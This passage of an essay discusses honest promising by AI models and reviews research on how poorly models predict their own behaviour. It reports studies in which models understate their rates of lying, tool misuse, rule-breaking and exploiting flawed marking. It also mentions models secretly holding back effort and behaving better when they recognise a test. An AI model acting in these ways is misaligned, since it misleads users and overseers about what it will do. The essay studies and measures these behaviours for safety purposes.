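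An assistant could also make an insincere promise just by accepting a task. Suppose a model agrees to do some work but already intends to do it worse than it could, and doesn't tell the user. The user would reasonably take its agreement as a promise to try.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies' written rules on honesty apply whether or not a model can make a promise. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models, by default, not to mislead users by making false statements or withholding important facts. They also ask models to be open about their confidence, their capabilities and what they did or failed to do. A chatbot that offers to finish a spreadsheet overnight, when it can't run overnight, misstates its capabilities and so breaks this rule.

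Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a very high standard of honesty that rules out even white lies. Under it, Claude should express exactly as much confidence as it has and try to predict its own behaviour accurately when asked. The constitution includes doing what one says one will do in its description of good professional conduct, and Claude should not secretly hold back effort. The honesty rules cover sincere statements, not role-play or persuasive writing that a user has requested, so a bluff could be acceptable in a game but not in a sincere statement to a customer.

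These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model can fall short without intending to deceive. The requirement to express accurate confidence is especially hard to meet, because a model has to accurately estimate how likely it is to keep each promise.

### How to promise under uncertainty

Given the invented keeping rates, the model could honestly promise three numbered points (95%) without qualification, but not exactly 120 words (30%). It could instead promise "about 120 words" or an upper limit. If the exact number matters, it could draft the reply and count the words before stating a length.

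For longer work, the model can promise to report on what it did, such as "I'll read each file first, and I'll tell you if I skip any." This helps only if the report is accurate, but the user can check it against the log. When nothing can carry out the promise, hedging doesn't make it honest. A chatbot that can't run tomorrow still misleads the user by saying "I'll try to remind you tomorrow." It should say that it can't send reminders.

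Adding "I may not manage this" to every promise would be accurate but nearly useless. Suppose a model makes 100 promises and keeps 80. If it hedges all of them, the user learns only that one in five will fail, not which ones to check. Suppose instead that it hedges 30, and 18 of those fail, along with 2 of the other 70. Plain promises then hold 97% of the time and hedged ones 40%, so the user can rely on the plain ones and knows to check the rest.

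To hedge only the promises it is at risk of breaking, a model needs some signal of which ones those are. Probes found such signals in small models, but the signals carried over poorly to unfamiliar instructions. A model without a reliable signal could still use the known average success rate for each kind of promise, which is low for hitting exact lengths and high for avoiding banned words.

Constant hedging can become a way of ignoring the truth. Liang and colleagues count vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement as a form of bullshit, and their shopping assistants used more of them after being trained for user satisfaction. A hedge such as "I'll try to be fairly brief" might also make a promise harder to keep, because it doesn't give the model a number to aim at, as "120 words" does.

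## What self-descriptions are worth for predicting a model's behaviour

To hedge the right promises, a model must be able to predict how it tends to behave. Users and developers often want such predictions too, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model. They might ask whether it would give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer, or break a company's rules if a customer kept pushing. The answer is a prediction about many future replies instead of one, and it is useful only if it gives the person asking good reason to change what they expect.

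In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared language models' predictions of their own behaviour with measurements of that behaviour. They prompted the models for every prediction and measured the behaviour separately, so their results concern self-predictions, not promises.

### Predicted and measured rates

The researchers used nine evaluations, covering knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to pushback, exploiting a flawed marking scheme, misusing tools, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers over to staff, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. They tested six small and mid-sized models. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

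Each evaluation measures a model's rate of some behaviour under several conditions. In the pushback evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects. The model answers 20 questions in a subject, a user insists that a different option is right, and the rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate for every subject, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which scores zero because a constant prediction doesn't show where the model is more likely to give in.

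These are the average correlations across models and evaluations:

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| Description of the situation, asked about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation, asked about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test items, asked about itself | +0.24 |
| Exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
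| Other models' average measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Suppose a model's rates average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and its forecast for one condition is one standard deviation above its usual forecast. The best linear estimate of its rate in that condition then rises by 15 points times the correlation between forecasts and actual rates. The increase is 0.6 points if the forecast is based on a description, 3.6 if on the exact items, and 8 if on other models' behaviour.

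Models also had little special advantage in predicting their own behaviour from records of it. When they saw their measured rates in other conditions, their forecasts had a correlation of +0.19 with their actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records and predicted those models' behaviour better, at +0.28.

### Why the question about AI agents in general matters

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the correlation of +0.24 reflected modest self-knowledge by showing the models the same items but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do. If a model knew something useful about itself in particular, its forecasts should get worse when the question is no longer about it. The forecasts did not get worse, and the correlation for self-predictions was 0.03 lower than for predictions about agents in general, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher.

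The two questions also differed slightly in wording, so the researchers ran a stricter version on the six smaller models. They removed "you" from the description and changed only the subject of the final question. With the items shown, the correlations were +0.37 for the question about the model and +0.38 for the general question.

A model could still answer the general question by working out what it would do itself. Models showed signs of this on the knowledge questions, where their predictions about another named model matched their own results better than that model's. But self-predictions fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as the predicting model's own (+0.27), so whatever the models were drawing on applied about equally to all of them.

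Self-predictions based on the items still had a partial correlation of +0.12 with behaviour after the researchers accounted for what other models did. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also come from reading the items well.

The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly more accurate than the smaller models', although the confidence interval includes improvements of up to 0.17.

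### How much there was to know

Low correlations can also come from poor measurement. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a test of 20 answers will typically miss it by about 10 points, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't match the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeated measurements to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect forecast would achieve. The typical self-prediction based on the items reached 27% of its ceiling, while predictions from other models' behaviour reached 69%. They left out cases where the ceiling was below about 0.71.

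Self-knowledge also can't help much where all models behave alike. The researchers estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

share = 1 − (r / c)²,

where r is the correlation between its rates and other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 56%.

The share was only about 4% for knowledge and 10% for exploiting the marking scheme, so failing to predict these is little evidence about self-knowledge. It was about 97% for breaking the airline's rules, but that test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each long conversation. Demographic bias is a better test because the share was 76% across 33 conditions, and the models could see the short questions in full. On that test, the question about the model and the question about AI agents in general both reached +0.26.

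The researchers excluded GPT-5.5 from the correlations because it never misused a forbidden tool in the final test of PropensityBench, which puts agents under escalating pressure to do so. Its rate was constant, so there was no pattern across conditions to predict. GPT-5.5 had correctly denied that it would misuse the tool, but every model gave the same denial, including those that did misuse it, so a user could not tell from the answer which models would. The models that could be scored underestimated their misuse rates by 42 points on average.

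### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself did change the level of its forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. For models that saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the final data, so it is weaker evidence than the claims they had fixed in advance.

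Part of the reason may be that models take "would you" as a request for a statement of policy. In the test of different wordings, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the same question was asked about AI agents in general. "I would not" sounds more like a promise than an estimate, but it predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Such answers also don't meet Anthropic's rule on self-prediction.

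The researchers recommend asking about AI agents in general and showing the exact items. This reduced the average understatement from 9 points to 2, but individual forecasts were no more accurate. Their average error was 24 points, compared with 23 for the self-predictions, because the general question also produced some large overestimates. For example, the predicted rate of lying under pressure was 28 points too high.

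### What training teaches a model about itself

Binder and colleagues successfully trained models to predict their own answers, which suggests that training might fix the problem. Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four models, using roughly 30,000 questions about properties such as the second word of a reply. They then tested whether the models had also learned about their general tendencies.

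| Model | Single-answer predictions that were correct | Correlation for general tendencies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting single answers, but hardly any better at describing how they tend to behave. The researchers' untested explanation is that a model can predict its second word from the same hidden state that would produce the word, but no single hidden state contains a rate such as giving in 30% of the time, which exists only across many conversations. A good score on single answers, whether in Binder and colleagues' work or on Introspect-Bench, is therefore not evidence that a model can report how often it lies or breaks rules.

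They also trained models directly on their own rates of answering "yes" to families of questions. The models became better at predicting their answers to new families, but the training also changed how they answered. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). Training it again on the new behaviour could change that behaviour too. The paper names Llama as the main example of forecasts that fit the old behaviour better, but in its table Llama's forecasts matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old (0.74), even though its behaviour changed most.

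Training can also improve a model's forecasts of its own behaviour by making it behave more like other models. On demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. The correlation between Llama's behaviour and other models' average behaviour rose by 0.13, so more than half of the first gain may have come from Llama behaving more like the others.

### When stated preferences did predict behaviour

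Some studies have found much stronger links between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to rank the recipients. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should donate to. The rankings based on the models' choices and on their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

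Asking a model which charity it prefers is very similar to asking it for advice, since it needs only to make the same choice again. The link between preference and behaviour mostly disappeared when the behaviour was less like the question. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Preferences showed no effect on longer tasks with tools, although that test was too small to detect a weak one.

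The donation study also had no control like the question about AI agents in general. If most assistants prefer the same charities, another model's ranking might have predicted a model's advice as well as its own ranking did.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. They fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and these rankings predicted 94% of the models' other choices. Then they told the models that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was the best. Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged the models to make an effort, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

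Hua, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, ranked models' values using the models' earlier answers to ordinary questions. These rankings correctly predicted between 62% and 88% of the models' choices between values, where guessing would get 50%. The result supports using past behaviour to predict future behaviour, but it doesn't support using self-descriptions, because the study didn't ask the models to describe their values.

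The format of the questions can also determine whether a model's self-descriptions correlate with its behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated value priorities with their choices in moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the questions about its values made it pick one of two, but about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends", which removed its weaker preferences from the ranking. When the models could answer "depends" in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below.

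Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of 16 values in its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This is closer to a commitment, because the model had its self-description in its input while choosing. Including the ranking rarely improved the match between ranking and choices, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. A ranking of 16 values guides a choice in a particular dilemma much less than a promise of "three points" guides a reply, so more specific promises may work better.

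Models' answers to personality questionnaires are mostly poor predictors of their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models describe their traits consistently but that the descriptions rarely predict what they do in tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models sometimes showed less of a trait where they had rated themselves higher on it. These questionnaires use traits devised for people, which may not suit models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used five traits based on how models differ, but self-ratings matched behaviour for only one of them, verbosity. So models may have some idea of whether they are wordy, but knowing whether a reply will have 120 words requires much more precision.

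### Predicting behaviour from hidden states

Probes avoid the flattering bias because they don't rely on what the model says. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt. The probes predicted what the model would do over its whole reply. In one task, the prompt required an answer in exactly three bullet points, and the probe predicted whether the reply would comply. The prompt imposed this constraint, but the same method could be used on promises the model makes itself.

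Their probes make a prediction only when they are confident enough. The researchers ran each probe on prompts not used in training, then chose the lowest confidence cut-off for which at least 90% of the predictions at or above it were right. Suppose a probe was at least 80% confident on 300 of 1,000 such prompts and was right about 270 of them. With a cut-off of 80%, it would make a prediction for about 30% of new prompts, and about one in ten of those predictions would be wrong.

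The probes made predictions much more often on some datasets than on others. For refusals, they made predictions on more than 15% of prompts in one dataset and 83% in another, and were right over 90% of the time. Failures to write valid JSON were harder to predict. The probes made no predictions on one of three datasets, and their lowest accuracy on the other two was 84%. The conference abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* also reports that a warning system based on the probes reduced successful attempts to bypass the model's safety training by 91%. The abstract doesn't report how many harmless requests the system blocked.

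The method comes from conformal prediction, which turns a predictor's confidence scores into a limit on its errors. In the standard version, the software gives a set of possible outcomes for each prompt, and the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a bad probe, though its sets will be larger. The guarantee requires the new prompts to be exchangeable with the ones used to set the cut-off, meaning that if someone shuffled them all together, no one could tell which were new.

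The limit applies on average, so it doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy for any particular prompt or kind of prompt. If a system makes 100 predictions and ten are wrong, all ten could be about JSON. The standard guarantee is also an average over all prompts, not just those where the probe is confident. Ashok and May chose the lowest cut-off that passed on a sample, and it may have passed partly by luck, so new predictions can fall below 90% accuracy even if nothing about the prompts has changed.

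A bigger problem is that the prompts may change, because a product attracts different users or people write prompts designed to fool the probe. Updating the model also breaks the assumption, because the old cut-off was set for a different model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for recognising high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, but every score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on a different dataset. Such drops are not inevitable, since accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on average when Ashok and May used probes in place of a model's written reasoning on classification datasets that the probes hadn't seen in training.

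The paper's probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model was about to give a wrong answer. The paper also lists long replies as a weakness, but the correlation between reply length and accuracy was only about −0.06.

Probes that read the text as the model writes it can detect a failure only after it has begun. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested probes for loops in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99% of these loops, but the typical first alarm came after the loop had started. On Llama and Apertus models, most alarms came before the loop started. A developer who wants to stop a broken promise before the user sees it needs to check when a probe gives warning, as well as how many failures it detects.

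### Which evidence to rely on

The best evidence of how a model will behave is how it has behaved in the same situation. Someone who needs 120-word summaries will learn more from 50 trial summaries than from asking the model whether it can write them. The trials have to be very similar to the real task. When Blandfort and Pawar had a model invent scenarios from a description, behaviour in those scenarios had a correlation of only +0.14 with the actual rates. Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it, according to the forum post *Stated values, revealed habits*, so logs of real use, where they exist, are better evidence than staged tests.

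If nobody has measured the model, the records of similar models are the next best evidence. They gave the best forecasts in the table above without anyone consulting the model. They work well where models behave alike, as on knowledge questions, but they were useless for predicting which airline rules a model would break (−0.09).

Probes rank third for most purposes because they need access to hidden states, often need about a thousand labelled examples, and may fail on new kinds of prompts. None of these studies compared probes directly with other models' records. A probe can be more useful than either kind of record for predicting a single reply, because a record gives the same rate for every prompt of the same type.

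A model's statements about what it will do are the weakest evidence for predicting its behaviour. When they are the only evidence available, it helps to show the model the actual task, ask it what AI agents in general would do, and ask several other models the same question. An assurance such as "I would never do that" should barely change anyone's expectations.

A promise about the reply that follows is different because it can affect the text, and a developer can count how often the model keeps it. If a developer finds that a model kept 95 of its last 100 promises to make three points, that record justifies some trust in the next one, as it would for any other measured behaviour.
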